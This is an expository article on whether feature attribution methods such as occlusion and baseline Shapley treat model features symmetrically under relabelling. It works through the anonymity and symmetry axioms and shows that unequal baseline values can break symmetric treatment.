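# Do feature attribution methods treat features symmetrically? Anonymity under relabelling and the role of baseline values

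## What does it mean to treat features symmetrically?

A machine learning model takes a list of input values, called features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default on a loan. Feature attribution methods explain this prediction by giving each feature a score for its part in producing the number. For one borrower, the score might be large for debt, smaller for income and close to zero for age. People use these scores when a model is too large or complex to understand by reading it.

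A model takes its features in some order, such as age in the first column, income in the second and debt in the third, but the order carries no meaning. If a programmer moved income to the first column and adjusted the model so that every prediction stayed the same, we would expect income to keep its attribution score. Not every attribution method guarantees this. Whether a method does depends on how it handles a missing feature and on what counts as "the same method" after the columns have moved, so answering the question requires exact definitions.

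The model f makes the prediction f(x) for the input being explained, x = (x_1, ..., x_d). A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to some alternative. The simplest alternative is a baseline, a second list of values b = (b_1, ..., b_d) in which b_i replaces x_i when feature i is absent. For an image the baseline might be a uniform grey, and for a table it might be all zeros or the column averages. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) treats attribution as dividing the entire difference between f(x) and the baseline prediction f(b) among the features. Not all methods produce scores that add up to this difference.

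### Scoring features by removing them

A great many methods work by taking features away and recording what happens to the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, brought 26 of them under one description with three parts: how the method removes features, which aspect of the model's behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, narrowed the last part to methods that return a number for each feature or group of features. That restriction let them write the whole class as a single formula. For one feature i it reads

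m(f, i)(x) = Σ_T α(T, i) · Φ(P_T f)(x)

where the sum runs over every set T of features, including the empty one.

The removal operator P_T must turn f into a function that does not depend on the features in T, and must leave f unchanged when T is empty. With a baseline, P_T replaces the entries in T with their baseline values and then applies f. Other operators average the output over replacement values drawn from data, or use a new model trained without the columns in T.

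The mapping Φ specifies the behaviour to explain. This is usually the prediction, in which case Φ changes nothing, but it can also be the model's error on one example, its average error over a dataset, or the variance of its output.

The aggregation weights α(T, i) are fixed numbers that combine the results for all the different removed sets into one score for feature i.

Occlusion is the simplest case. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for images in 2014: slide a grey square across the picture, record the change in output at each location, and give each pixel the average change over the squares that cover it. In a table the square shrinks to a single feature, and the score becomes

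f(x) − f(x with b_i in place of x_i).

The weights are 1 for the empty set, −1 for the set {i}, and 0 for everything else.

A method can use those weights and still measure something different. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) also compares "everything present" with "everything but feature i", but it retrains the model without the feature and measures average error instead of a single prediction. Gevaert and Saeys point out that a feature can change a model's output a lot while barely improving its accuracy. Such a feature would have a large occlusion score and a small LOCO score. Separating the choices also matters for symmetry. When the behaviour is simply the prediction, an arbitrary preference for one column over another can enter through the weights or the removal operator, and checking one does not rule out a preference in the other.

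### The coalition game behind an explanation

Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, is known to miss the effect of features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a model returns the larger of two feature values, both values are 1, and both baselines are 0. Replacing either feature with its baseline leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, even though replacing both would lower the output to 0.

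The Shapley value avoids this by considering every combination of present and absent features. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players create value together and how to divide it. A coalition game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a worth v(S) to every set S of players, with v(∅) = 0. A "value" is a rule that assigns a score φ_i(v) to each player i in any such game. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and define v(S) as the model's output when we keep the entries of x in S and fill in the rest from the baseline b. If f(b) is not zero, we subtract it from every worth so that v(∅) = 0, which leaves the differences between worths unchanged.

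Gevaert and Saeys work with a three-player game in which the players alone are worth 1, 2 and 4, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 3, 5 and 7, and all three together are worth 8. It is easy to build a model that produces this game. Take

f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3 + x_2x_3

at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Each feature adds its own amount, and features 2 and 3 add a further 1 when both are present.

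The amount by which player i raises the worth of a coalition on joining it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is the player's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value is a particular average of these:

φ_i(v) = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here S runs over the sets that do not contain i, |S| is the number of players in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The formula therefore averages within each coalition size first and then across sizes. Equivalently, if the players enter a room one by one in random order, with all n! orders equally likely, a player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds on arrival.

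In the example, player 2 adds 2 in the three orders where player 3 comes later and 3 in the three orders where player 3 comes earlier, so its average is 2.5. The same reasoning gives 4.5 for player 3. Player 1 adds 1 to every coalition, so it scores 1. The three scores sum to 8, the difference between the prediction and the baseline. For the same model and input, occlusion gives 1, 3 and 5. These sum to 9 because occlusion counts the joint bonus twice, once for feature 2 and once for feature 3.

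### Renaming the players

To rename the players, let π be a permutation, a rule that gives each player i a new label π(i) so that no two players share a label. Write πS for the set of new labels for the players in S. The relabelled game πv satisfies (πv)(πS) = v(S), so a group keeps its worth under its new names. If π swaps players 1 and 2, the example game changes as follows.

| Coalition | Worth in v | Worth in πv |
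|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 2 |
| {2} | 2 | 1 |
| {3} | 4 | 4 |
| {1,2} | 3 | 3 |
| {1,3} | 5 | 7 |
| {2,3} | 7 | 5 |
| {1,2,3} | 8 | 8 |

The Shapley values go from (1, 2.5, 4.5) to (2.5, 1, 4.5). The first two scores have traded places along with the labels, and nothing else has happened. Game anonymity is the requirement that this always works:

φ_i(v) = φ_π(i)(πv), for every game v, every permutation π and every player i.

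In words, a player's score in the original game equals the score, in the relabelled game, of whoever now carries that player's new label.

Anonymity is a modest requirement that even a poor rule can meet. Gevaert and Saeys consider a rule that gives each player the average worth of the coalitions that include that player. In the example, it yields 4.25, 5 and 6. The total is far above 8, and player 1 gets 4.25 despite never adding more than 1 to any coalition. Yet after the swap the scores are 5, 4.25 and 6, as anonymity requires, and the rule meets the requirement for any other relabelling too.

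One rule that violates anonymity adds players in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 and scores each by the amount added on entering. In the example game, the scores are (1, 2, 5). Swapping players 1 and 2 gives (2, 1, 5), as anonymity requires. But swapping players 2 and 3 gives (1, 4, 3) instead of the required (1, 5, 2), because the joint bonus always goes to whichever of the two players who create it has the higher number. Anonymity must hold for all permutations and all games, so one successful swap is weak evidence for it.

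The fixed order fails anonymity because of how it weights coalitions. When a rule takes a weighted average of marginal contributions, anonymity requires the weight on a coalition to depend only on its size. The Shapley value meets this condition, and so does single-feature occlusion, which puts all its weight on the coalition of all the other features.

A weaker property concerns only players who are interchangeable within a single game. Players i and j are symmetric in v if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither of them. The Symmetry axiom requires symmetric players to get equal scores. It follows from anonymity in two lines:

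1. Let σ swap i and j and leave everyone else alone. If i and j are symmetric in v, then exchanging one for the other never alters a worth, so σv = v.
2. Anonymity then gives φ_i(v) = φ_σ(i)(σv) = φ_j(v).

Symmetry can be much weaker than Anonymity. In the example game, no two players are symmetric, so Symmetry does not restrict their scores. Anonymity still ties those scores to the scores in five other games, one for each way of shuffling the labels.

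Symmetry does not imply anonymity in general. A rule that gives every player the worth of player 1 alone satisfies Symmetry trivially, because all scores are equal. In the example, everyone gets 1, but after players 1 and 2 swap labels everyone gets 2, so anonymity fails. Malawski shows that for additive values (those for which the scores in a sum of two games are the sums of the scores), the two properties are equivalent under either of two mild conditions: a player who never changes any worth scores zero, or the scores add up to v(N). *Equal treatment, symmetry and Banzhaf value axiomatizations* (2002) gives a closely related equivalence for linear values, provided that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition scores that amount. The Shapley value meets all of these conditions.

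### Two properties, one name

Much of the literature uses the word "symmetry" for the stronger property, the one about relabelling. Gevaert and Saeys warn of this and cite Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, as an example. Dubey, Neyman and Weber had already used the word this way in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979), where they state a condition on every permutation of the players and call it the symmetry axiom. Young does the same in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* and says he is following Shapley. Sobolev also does so in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value*, which credits the axiom to Shapley's original 1953 paper.

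By contrast, *Advances in Value Theory* (1990) uses "symmetry or equal treatment" for the weaker property, that identical players receive equal values. A sentence such as "the Shapley value satisfies symmetry" can therefore refer to either property, and readers can tell which only from the accompanying formula.

Confusing the two properties causes few problems within game theory, because the values people usually study have both or neither. For example, the standard uniqueness theorem identifies the Shapley value as the only value that is linear and anonymous, distributes exactly v(N), and gives a player who always adds the same amount that amount. Gevaert and Saeys's version of the proof uses anonymity only for games in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains a certain group and 0 otherwise. The members of that group are symmetric players, so the weaker axiom would have been enough.

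The more serious problem for explaining models is that both properties are statements about v, which is undefined until someone decides how to remove features.

### Relabelling the model itself

For this reason, Gevaert and Saeys restate the game axioms as "functional axioms", which refer directly to the model f. They use these axioms to describe what a method guarantees, and do not claim that every good method must satisfy them.

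Two features are symmetric in f if swapping their values in any input leaves the output unchanged, as in f(x) = x_1 + x_2. Functional symmetry, the weaker condition, requires that features i and j get equal scores when they are symmetric in f and have equal values in the input, x_i = x_j.

The condition on the values is essential. At the input (3, 1) the two features of x_1 + x_2 play the same role in the model, but one of them supplies three times as much of the total. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, use this same function to separate two requirements. What they call weak symmetry requires equal scores only at inputs like (3, 3), while strong symmetry requires them at every input. (Their "strong symmetry" is not game anonymity either, which adds one more entry to the list of clashing names.)

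They then prove that strong symmetry contradicts three common axioms. Their argument uses a model that counts how many of two features are at or above zero. Let both baseline values be negative and take the input (1, −1), so that the count is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The model is the sum of two smaller ones, each of which depends on a single feature:

- In the first, only feature 1 affects the output. Sensitivity (a feature with no effect scores zero) and Completeness (the scores add up to f(x) − f(b)) leave only one possible answer, (1, 0).
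- In the second, only feature 2 has any effect, and at this input the output equals its baseline value, so the same two axioms give (0, 0).

Under Linearity, the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the models' scores, so the scores for the full count must be (1, 0). But the count is symmetric in its two features, so strong symmetry and Completeness together require (1/2, 1/2). No method can give both answers. (1, 0) is plainly the sensible one, since feature 2 is below zero and contributed nothing to the count.

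Functional anonymity is the stronger of the two functional properties, and it is the one that captures the thought about moving columns. It requires, for every permutation π, model f, input x and set of features S,

m(πf, S)(πx) = m(f, πS)(x).

Here, πx is the reordered input, whose i-th entry is x_π(i). πf is the model adjusted to accept the reordered input, so that (πf)(πx) = f(x) and no prediction changes. S is the set of positions being scored, usually a single position. The left-hand side is the score at S after the reordering. The right-hand side is the score that the features now at S had before the reordering, when they were at positions πS.

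If the columns are (age, income, debt) and the permutation is π = (2, 3, 1), the new order is (income, debt, age), because the first place receives the second entry, the second place the third, and the third place the first. When S = {1}, the equation requires income's score in the first column of the new table to equal its score in the second column of the old one.

In this notation, a permutation π acts in opposite directions on games and on vectors. When π relabels a game, player 1 gets the label π(1), so under (2, 3, 1) player 1 becomes player 2. When the same π relabels a vector, it moves entry 2 to place 1. The two conventions agree on swaps, because a swap is its own inverse, but they differ on cycles of three or more. A test for anonymity that mixes them up will therefore pass a correct method on every swap and wrongly fail it on longer cycles.

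Mathematicians call this kind of property equivariance, which means that when features are relabelled, each score moves with its feature. Under invariance, the scores would stay in the same positions. Equivariance does not require the scores to be equal. The model behind the three-player game has Shapley values of 1, 2.5 and 4.5, and with its baseline of zeros, each value stays with its feature under any reordering. An anonymous method can give one feature a score a hundred times larger than another's, provided that the difference comes from the model and the input rather than the column number.

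Functional anonymity implies functional symmetry. Suppose features i and j are symmetric in f and x_i = x_j, and let π swap them. Then πf = f, because swapping the two features doesn't change the model's output, and πx = x, because the two entries are equal. The equation therefore reduces to m(f, i)(x) = m(f, j)(x). The converse also fails here, because a method that gave every feature the occlusion score of column 1 would satisfy functional symmetry but violate functional anonymity.

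The same m appears on both sides of the equation, so the behaviour, the weights and the removal operators all stay fixed while the model and the input are reordered. The original image version of occlusion fails the equation because its weights stay fixed. Its sliding square groups each pixel with its neighbours, so if one shuffles the pixels (and adjusts the model to match), the square covers different parts of the picture and the scores change.

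For single features, the weights don't break anonymity, but the baseline can. Suppose the baseline is (40, 30,000, 5,000) for age, income and debt. If reordering moves income to the first column, a fixed removal operator will "remove" income by setting it to 40. Rearranging the baseline along with the columns would make the scores follow their features, but it would also change the removal operator, and functional anonymity tests the original one. Game anonymity cannot detect the problem because it relabels the players only after the baseline values have gone into v. The simplest solution is to use the same baseline value for every feature, b = (c, ..., c), so that reordering leaves the baseline unchanged. The equation also applies to methods that never remove a feature outright, such as integrated gradients, which depends on a baseline because it accumulates the model's gradient along the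 straight line from b to x.

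## Why does giving every feature the same baseline make a method anonymous?

Gevaert and Saeys work through the problem on a small model with three features:

f(x) = x_1 + x_2² + x_3³

The method they apply to it is roughly occlusion in reverse. To score a feature, it keeps that feature's value, replaces the other two with their baseline values, and reports the output. Feature 2 therefore scores

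f(b_1, x_2, b_3) = b_1 + x_2² + b_3³.

Now reorder the features with π = (2, 3, 1). The new input is πx = (x_2, x_3, x_1). For every prediction to stay the same, the adjusted model has to square whatever arrives in position 1, cube whatever arrives in position 2, and leave position 3 alone:

(πf)(y) = y_3 + y_1² + y_2³

Feature 2 now sits in position 1, so functional anonymity requires the new score of position 1 to equal the old score of feature 2. To compute the new score, the method keeps x_2 in position 1 and fills the other positions from the baseline. The baseline has not moved, so position 2 gets b_2 and position 3 gets b_3. The new score is

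b_3 + x_2² + b_2³.

The x_2² term has survived the move, but the other two terms have changed because features 1 and 3 now get different replacements.

| Position after reordering | Feature now there | Replacement before | Replacement now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none, kept | none, kept |
| 2 | 3 | b_3 | b_2 |
| 3 | 1 | b_1 | b_3 |

Suppose x_2 = 3 and b = (1, 2, 0). The score of feature 2 is 1 + 9 + 0 = 10 before the reordering and 0 + 9 + 8 = 17 after it. The score rises by 70%, even though the model's predictions and the value of feature 2 are unchanged. With b = (1, 1, 1), the score is 11 both times, because reordering the features doesn't change the baseline value each one gets.

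An unequal baseline can also pass by luck. With b = (0, 0, 1) and input (5, 3, 2), feature 2 scores 0 + 9 + 1 = 10 before the reordering and 1 + 9 + 0 = 10 after it. These scores match only because 1³ = 1, and the other features' scores do change: feature 3 goes from 8 to 9 and feature 1 from 6 to 5. If the model's last term becomes 2x_3³, feature 2's score changes too, from 11 to 10. Functional anonymity must hold for every model, permutation and feature, so establishing it takes a general argument.

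### The permutations a baseline allows

After a relabelling by π, position i holds feature π(i). If the method removes position i, a fixed baseline puts b_i there. Before the relabelling, removing the same feature would have meant replacing it with b_π(i). The two calculations therefore feed the model identical numbers whenever

b_i = b_π(i) for every i,

or, more briefly, πb = b. In terms of the removal operator, the condition gives

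P_T(πf)(πx) = P_πT f(x)

for every model f, input x and set T of positions. Removing positions T from the reordered model has the same effect as removing the features that now occupy them from the original model.

No weaker condition on the baseline is enough. Suppose b_i and b_π(i) differ for some position i. Removing feature π(i) from the model f(x) = x_π(i) gives the output b_π(i) in the original order and b_i in the new one. The permutations that are safe for all models are therefore exactly those that leave b unchanged.

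A removal operator is anonymous if the equation holds for every permutation, including the swap of any two features i and j. That swap leaves b unchanged only if b_i = b_j, so all the entries must be equal, which gives the shared baseline b = (c, ..., c). The value c can be any number. A baseline of all zeros and a baseline of all 30,000s are equally anonymous, even though 30,000 is not a plausible value for a feature such as age.

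### Features that share a value

A baseline with unequal entries can still allow some reorderings. Suppose a table has six columns and the baseline is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Shuffling the first four columns among themselves or swapping the last two leaves the baseline unchanged, so 4! × 2! = 48 of the 720 permutations are safe. Moving a column from one group to the other changes its replacement value, and the guarantee no longer holds. If all six entries were different, as column averages usually are, only the original order would be safe.

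Features with the same baseline value remain interchangeable. If two of them are symmetric in the model and have equal values in the input, a method with anonymous weights must give them equal scores, because swapping them also leaves the baseline unchanged. The method need not give equal scores to two features with different baseline values, and part of any gap between their scores may come from the baseline.

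In a colour image, for example, each pixel's red, green and blue values are separate features. A uniform orange baseline has the same three values at every pixel, but those values differ from one another. The red values are therefore interchangeable across the image, as are the green values and the blue values, but a red value is not interchangeable with a blue one. A uniform grey baseline makes all the features interchangeable, provided that the three channels use the same scale.

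Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, use a related condition for models whose predictions do not change when certain transformations are applied to the input. One example is a model that detects abnormal heartbeats in electrocardiograms. Shifting the whole recording in time, with the end wrapping around to the beginning, does not affect the diagnosis, so the attribution scores should shift with the recording. To guarantee this for gradient-based attribution methods, Crabbé and van der Schaar require a baseline that the transformations leave unchanged.

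Their setting is narrower than functional anonymity. If f(πx) = f(x) for every input, the adjusted model πf is just f, so the model doesn't need to be rewritten after the move. They also leave out ordinary tables, which have no time axis or grid for a transformation to act on. But the heartbeat example shows that a tiny fraction of the permutations is enough to force a shared baseline. A recording of 1,000 measurements has 1,000! permutations, and only 1,000 of them are such shifts. For any two moments, some shift moves one to the other, so a baseline that all these shifts leave unchanged must have the same value throughout.

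### When a shared baseline is necessary

The removal operator is anonymous exactly when every feature has the same baseline. A method with an unequal baseline can still have scores that don't depend on column order, because it might not use its replacement values. For example, a rule that gave every feature the score f(x) would be anonymous with any baseline, though it would be useless.

Occlusion does use them, and a very simple model is enough to show that it needs a shared baseline. Let the model return the value of feature i and ignore everything else, f(x) = x_i. Replacing feature i changes the output from x_i to b_i, so its occlusion score is

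x_i − b_i.

Now swap features i and j. The value x_i moves to position j, and the adjusted model reads it from there. Occlusion replaces it with the baseline value for position j, so the score becomes

x_i − b_j.

Anonymity requires the two scores to be equal, which means b_i = b_j. The same argument applies to every pair of features, so occlusion is anonymous only if all features have the same baseline.

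The argument extends well beyond occlusion. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that Completeness and Sensitivity together determine the feature scores for any model that depends on a single feature. If the output is g(x_j) for some function g, then feature j must score g(x_j) − g(b_j) and every other feature must score zero. Setting g(x_j) = x_j gives the occlusion score again, and the swap produces the same contradiction. Every method that satisfies both axioms relative to a fixed baseline must therefore give every feature the same baseline value to be anonymous. Such methods include integrated gradients and baseline Shapley, which is the Shapley value of the game in which absent features take their baseline values.

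### From the removal rule to the scores

A shared baseline is sufficient for anonymity only if the weights a method uses to combine the outputs for different removed sets don't depend on the column number. The rule that adds players in a fixed order failed anonymity even with a baseline of zeros, because its weights depend on the column number.

Gevaert and Saeys cover the general case in two propositions, numbered 39 and 53. Together they establish that a method which explains the model's output satisfies functional anonymity if its removal operator is anonymous and the rule that turns the resulting coalition game into scores satisfies game anonymity. The proof translates a relabelling of the model into a relabelling of the game:

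1. Let v be the coalition game for the original model and input, and w the game for the reordered ones. Because the removal operator is anonymous, keeping the positions in S after the reordering gives the same output as keeping the features πS before it. So w(S) = v(πS) for every S.
2. This equation means that v is the game w with its players relabelled by π, or v = πw.
3. Let φ be the rule that assigns the scores. Game anonymity gives φ_i(w) = φ_π(i)(πw), which equals φ_π(i)(v). The left-hand side is the score at position i after the reordering, and the right-hand side is the score that the feature now at position i had before it.

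The last line is functional anonymity for single features. The first step depends on the removal operator and the third on the weights, so one can check the two separately.

Building the coalition game means subtracting the baseline prediction from every worth, but some methods skip this step. The method in the three-feature example reports f(b_1, x_2, b_3), which is the worth of feature 2 alone plus the baseline prediction f(b). In general, a feature's score is its score in the game plus f(b) times the sum of the method's weights for that feature. Gevaert and Saeys leave this extra term out of their proof. The term does not break anonymity as long as the weights have the same sum for every feature, because an anonymous removal operator also keeps the baseline prediction unchanged under relabelling. The sum is 0 for occlusion, whose weights are 1 and −1, and 1 for every feature in the three-feature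 example. But a method's weights could add the baseline prediction to the score of column 1 only. Functional anonymity would then fail, even though the scores in the game would be unaffected.

The restriction to methods that explain the output matters too. Consider a method that measures how much a model's average error over a dataset rises when a feature is missing. The dataset has columns of its own. If the model expects the new column order and the dataset stays in the old one, the model will read incomes as ages, and the resulting errors will have little to do with the features' importance. Such a method has a second place where column order can get in, and a shared baseline only closes the first. (Drawing replacement values from data, instead of using a baseline, raises a similar difficulty.)

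Occlusion meets all the conditions once its baseline is shared, because its weights satisfy game anonymity. The argument from f(x) = x_i shows that a shared baseline is also necessary, so single-feature occlusion is anonymous if and only if all its baseline values are equal.

For example, the two features in the model f(x) = x_1x_2 are symmetric. At the input (2, 2), they have the same value and the output is 4.

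| Baseline | Output without feature 1 | Output without feature 2 | Occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 × 2 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 | (4, 4) |
| (0, 1) | 0 × 2 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | (4, 2) |

With the second baseline, feature 1 looks twice as important as feature 2. This difference comes entirely from comparing one feature with 0 and the other with 1, not from the model or the input. Even functional symmetry, the weaker property, fails here.

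### Moving the baseline along with the features

So far, we have reordered the features without reordering the baseline. This can look unreasonable in practice. In the loan example, it replaces a borrower's income with 40, the baseline value meant for age. A sensible analyst who reordered the table would reorder the baseline too.

We can build that into the test. Write m_b for the method with baseline b, and require

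m_πb(πf, S)(πx) = m_b(f, πS)(x).

When the baseline is permuted along with the features, removed position i receives entry i of πb, which is b_π(i). The feature received the same value before the move, so the method is anonymous for any baseline, as long as the weights are anonymous. In the three-feature example, b = (1, 2, 0) becomes πb = (2, 0, 1). The new score of feature 2 is 1 + 9 + 0 = 10, the same as its old score, whereas the fixed baseline gave 17.

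*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to using power indices to explain models, supports this way of testing. Its "weak anonymity" principle lets a permutation act on everything that specifies the game. This is needed for the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value for players who come in predefined blocks. If a feature is renamed, the list of blocks has to use the new name too, or the renaming would move the feature into a different block. The guide makes this point about blocks, not baselines, but the same reasoning applies. A baseline assigns each feature a number, much as a block structure assigns it a group, and one can argue that a complete renaming must update both.

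Still, the second test misses unequal treatment that the first detects. For the product model with baseline (0, 1), occlusion gives scores of (4, 2). Swapping the columns changes neither the model nor the input, but the baseline becomes (1, 0) and the scores become (2, 4). Each score has moved with its feature, so occlusion passes. But one feature still scores twice as much as the other, even though both have the same value and play the same role in the model. The earlier proof that anonymity implies symmetry doesn't apply here because it relied on a swap that left everything unchanged, and this swap changes the baseline.

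Moving each baseline value with its feature tests whether the feature's column number affects its score. This is the right test for software that stores baselines by feature name, so that income's baseline is 30,000 whichever column income is in. A failure points to a programming error or to weights that depend on position, as in the fixed-order rule.

Holding the baseline fixed tests whether anything besides the model and the input can make the method, baseline included, treat features differently. Anyone who wants to interpret a difference between two scores as a fact about the model needs this stronger guarantee. The fixed test also matches a mistake that can happen in practice. A program might store the baseline as a bare list of numbers, and a later version of the dataset might reorder the columns. If someone updates the model but forgets the list, the predictions will all be correct,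 so nothing will look wrong, but the scores will be computed with the wrong replacement values. When every feature has the same baseline, this mistake is harmless because reordering leaves the list unchanged (πb = b), which also makes the two tests identical.

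## Does the Shapley value's symmetry axiom guarantee symmetric treatment?

The Shapley value satisfies both Anonymity and Symmetry, but these axioms apply to the coalition game v, which already depends on the baseline values. If those values are unequal, two features with the same role in the model can become two players with different roles in the game. The Shapley value can then give them different scores without violating either axiom.

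Gevaert and Saeys make this point using baseline Shapley and the model f(x) = x_1 + x_2. Take the input (5, 5) and the baseline (0, 3). The features are symmetric and have equal values. Keeping only feature 1 gives an output of 5 + 3 = 8, keeping only feature 2 gives 0 + 5 = 5, and keeping neither gives 3. After we subtract the baseline prediction of 3, the game is

v({1}) = 5, v({2}) = 2, v({1, 2}) = 7.

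Each player adds the same amount whether it enters first or second, so the scores are (5, 2). Because v({1}) and v({2}) differ, the players are not symmetric and the Symmetry axiom doesn't apply.

The axiom can also force equal scores on features with unequal values. If the input is (5, 8) and the baseline is still (0, 3), keeping either feature alone gives an output of 8. The players are now symmetric, so both features must get the same score, which is 5.

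The model f(x) = x_1x_2 at the input (2, 2) shows what happens when features interact.

| Features kept | Output with baseline (0, 0) | Output with baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Feature 1 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Feature 2 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Both | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| **Baseline Shapley scores** | **(2, 2)** | **(3, 1)** |

With the baseline (0, 1), feature 1 adds 2 if it enters first and 4 if it enters second, for an average of 3. Feature 2 adds 0 if it enters first and 2 if it enters second, for an average of 1. Occlusion gave (4, 2) in the same situation, so the gap between the features is 2 under both methods. Averaging over every order of entry therefore doesn't even out the effect of the baseline.

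A little algebra shows why. For any two players i and j, subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives

φ_i(v) − φ_j(v) = (1/(n−1)) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})] / C(n−2, |S|)

where S runs over the sets that contain neither player. This is again an average, this time of the change in worth when i takes j's place in a coalition. Now suppose that features i and j are symmetric in the model and both have the value a in the input. In S ∪ {i}, one of the two features has the value a and the other has b_j. In S ∪ {j}, one has the value a and the other has b_i. Since the model doesn't care which is which, the term in brackets is just the change in output when a single value moves from b_i to b_j. The whole gap between the scores comes from the baseline. If the model's output rises with both features, the one with the lower baseline value can never get the lower score.

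The gap can still be zero when the baseline values differ. With the baseline (0, 3) and the input (5, 5), the model that returns the larger of two values still outputs 5 if we replace either feature alone with its baseline value, so both features score 1. But for x_1 + x_2 the gap is b_2 − b_1, and we can build the same model from any pair of features. Baseline Shapley therefore satisfies functional symmetry only if all the baseline values are equal. In that case it also satisfies functional anonymity, by Gevaert and Saeys's Propositions 39 and 53.

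### Equal inputs and equal baselines

Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, word the axiom differently. Their version of Symmetry applies to the model instead of the game, and it requires features i and j to get equal scores if

- the model is symmetric in i and j,
- x_i = x_j, and
- b_i = b_j.

Baseline Shapley satisfies this version whatever the baseline is, because every term in the formula for the gap is zero when all three conditions hold. If the baseline values differ, as they do in (0, 3), the axiom doesn't apply, so it allows scores of (5, 2). Those scores violate functional symmetry, which drops the condition b_i = b_j.

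The argument for keeping the condition is that an attribution explains a change, which depends on both the starting and ending values. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm that buys a good from abroad. Its spending is the amount it buys, times the foreign price, times the exchange rate. The baseline is last quarter's figures and the input is this quarter's. If the amount stays at 4 and the exchange rate at 2, while the price rises from 1 to 2, spending goes from 8 to 16, and baseline Shapley attributes the entire increase to the price.

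Price and exchange rate are symmetric in this model and both now equal 2, so functional symmetry would require them to receive equal attributions. That would be absurd, because the exchange rate never changed. Sun and Sundararajan therefore describe their anonymity axiom as the idea that variables should be treated equally "up to their initial and final values".

In *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021) use the conditional wording for a similar problem. They want to explain why a model's predictions differ between two samples, such as a lender's training data and its actual applicants. The players can be features, groups of rows, or combinations of the two, and removing a player means replacing its values with the matching ones from a reference sample. The axiom requires equal scores for two players on which the model depends symmetrically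 only if their values agree in both samples. Here too the baseline records something that happened, and ignoring differences within it would defeat the purpose of explaining the change in predictions.

Explaining a single prediction is often less clear-cut because there is no natural baseline. To explain a prediction about a loan applicant, for example, an analyst might use the column averages but could have picked another baseline. Someone who sees scores of 5 and 2 without seeing the baseline will probably conclude that the model relies more on feature 1, even though x_1 + x_2 relies on both features equally. Functional symmetry, unlike the conditional version, rules out this misreading.

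So the choice between the wordings depends on whether the baseline b is part of the question or part of the method. If we are asking about the change from b to x, the baseline is part of the question, and features with different baseline values are not in the same position. If we are asking about the prediction at x, the baseline is part of the method, and a difference between scores that comes only from b is a defect.

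It would be unfair to call the extra condition a loophole, though. Completeness and Sensitivity already fix the scores for a model that depends on one feature, and Sun and Sundararajan prove that Linearity extends this to sums of such models, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + ... + f_d(x_d). Feature i must then score

f_i(x_i) − f_i(b_i).

For x_1 + x_2 at (5, 5) with the baseline (0, 3), any method that satisfies the three axioms must give the scores (5, 2), whether or not it is based on the Shapley value. Without its condition on the baseline, Symmetry would require equal scores here, and no method could satisfy all four axioms for every baseline. A method can therefore guarantee functional symmetry only if it gives up one of the other three axioms or excludes unequal baselines.

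### Where everyone starts from zero

The axioms come from economics, where the condition on the baseline goes unstated. In a cost-sharing problem, each agent i demands a quantity x_i of some good, serving all of them costs C(x), and a method divides the bill. For example, three towns might split the cost of a shared reservoir from which they draw different amounts of water. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) sets out a standard version in which costs never fall as demands rise and C(0) = 0.

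One well-known solution, the Shapley-Shubik method, applies the Shapley formula to stand-alone costs (Moulin 2002, *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*). A group's stand-alone cost is what it would cost to serve its members if nobody else demanded anything. Shapley-Shubik is therefore baseline Shapley with a baseline of zeros.

Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, supplied the axioms that Sundararajan and Najmi adapted. In cost sharing, two agents who affect the cost symmetrically and have equal demands must pay equal shares. Their baselines are always equal because every agent's baseline is zero, which is a natural choice because it means that the agent goes unserved. Many features have no such natural zero. A borrower's age can't be absent, and the zero point of a temperature depends on the scale. When the baseline can be any vector b, the axiom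 has to state explicitly that the two features' baselines are equal.

Cost sharing also has a much stronger principle of equal treatment. Moulin and Vohra mention the principle that equal demands should carry equal charges even if one agent is more expensive to serve. Many postal services follow it and charge the same for rural and urban letters. Applied to a model, it would give two features with equal values equal scores even if the model used only one of them. This contradicts Sensitivity, which gives an unused feature a score of zero. Attribution methods that satisfy Sensitivity therefore can't follow this principle, and for them the symmetry of the model always matters.

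### Turning attribution into cost sharing

Cost-sharing results apply to attribution only if we can remove the arbitrary baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi do this with an axiom about units of measurement.

Suppose we re-express feature i as c·x_i + d, where c is nonzero, convert its baseline b_i in the same way, and adjust the model to undo the conversion before predicting. Affine scale invariance requires every score to stay the same. For example, a temperature of 25°C with a baseline of 15°C should get the same score as 77°F with a baseline of 59°F. Baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom because it gives the model only x_i or b_i for feature i. The adjusted model converts either one back to its original value, so every coalition keeps its worth.

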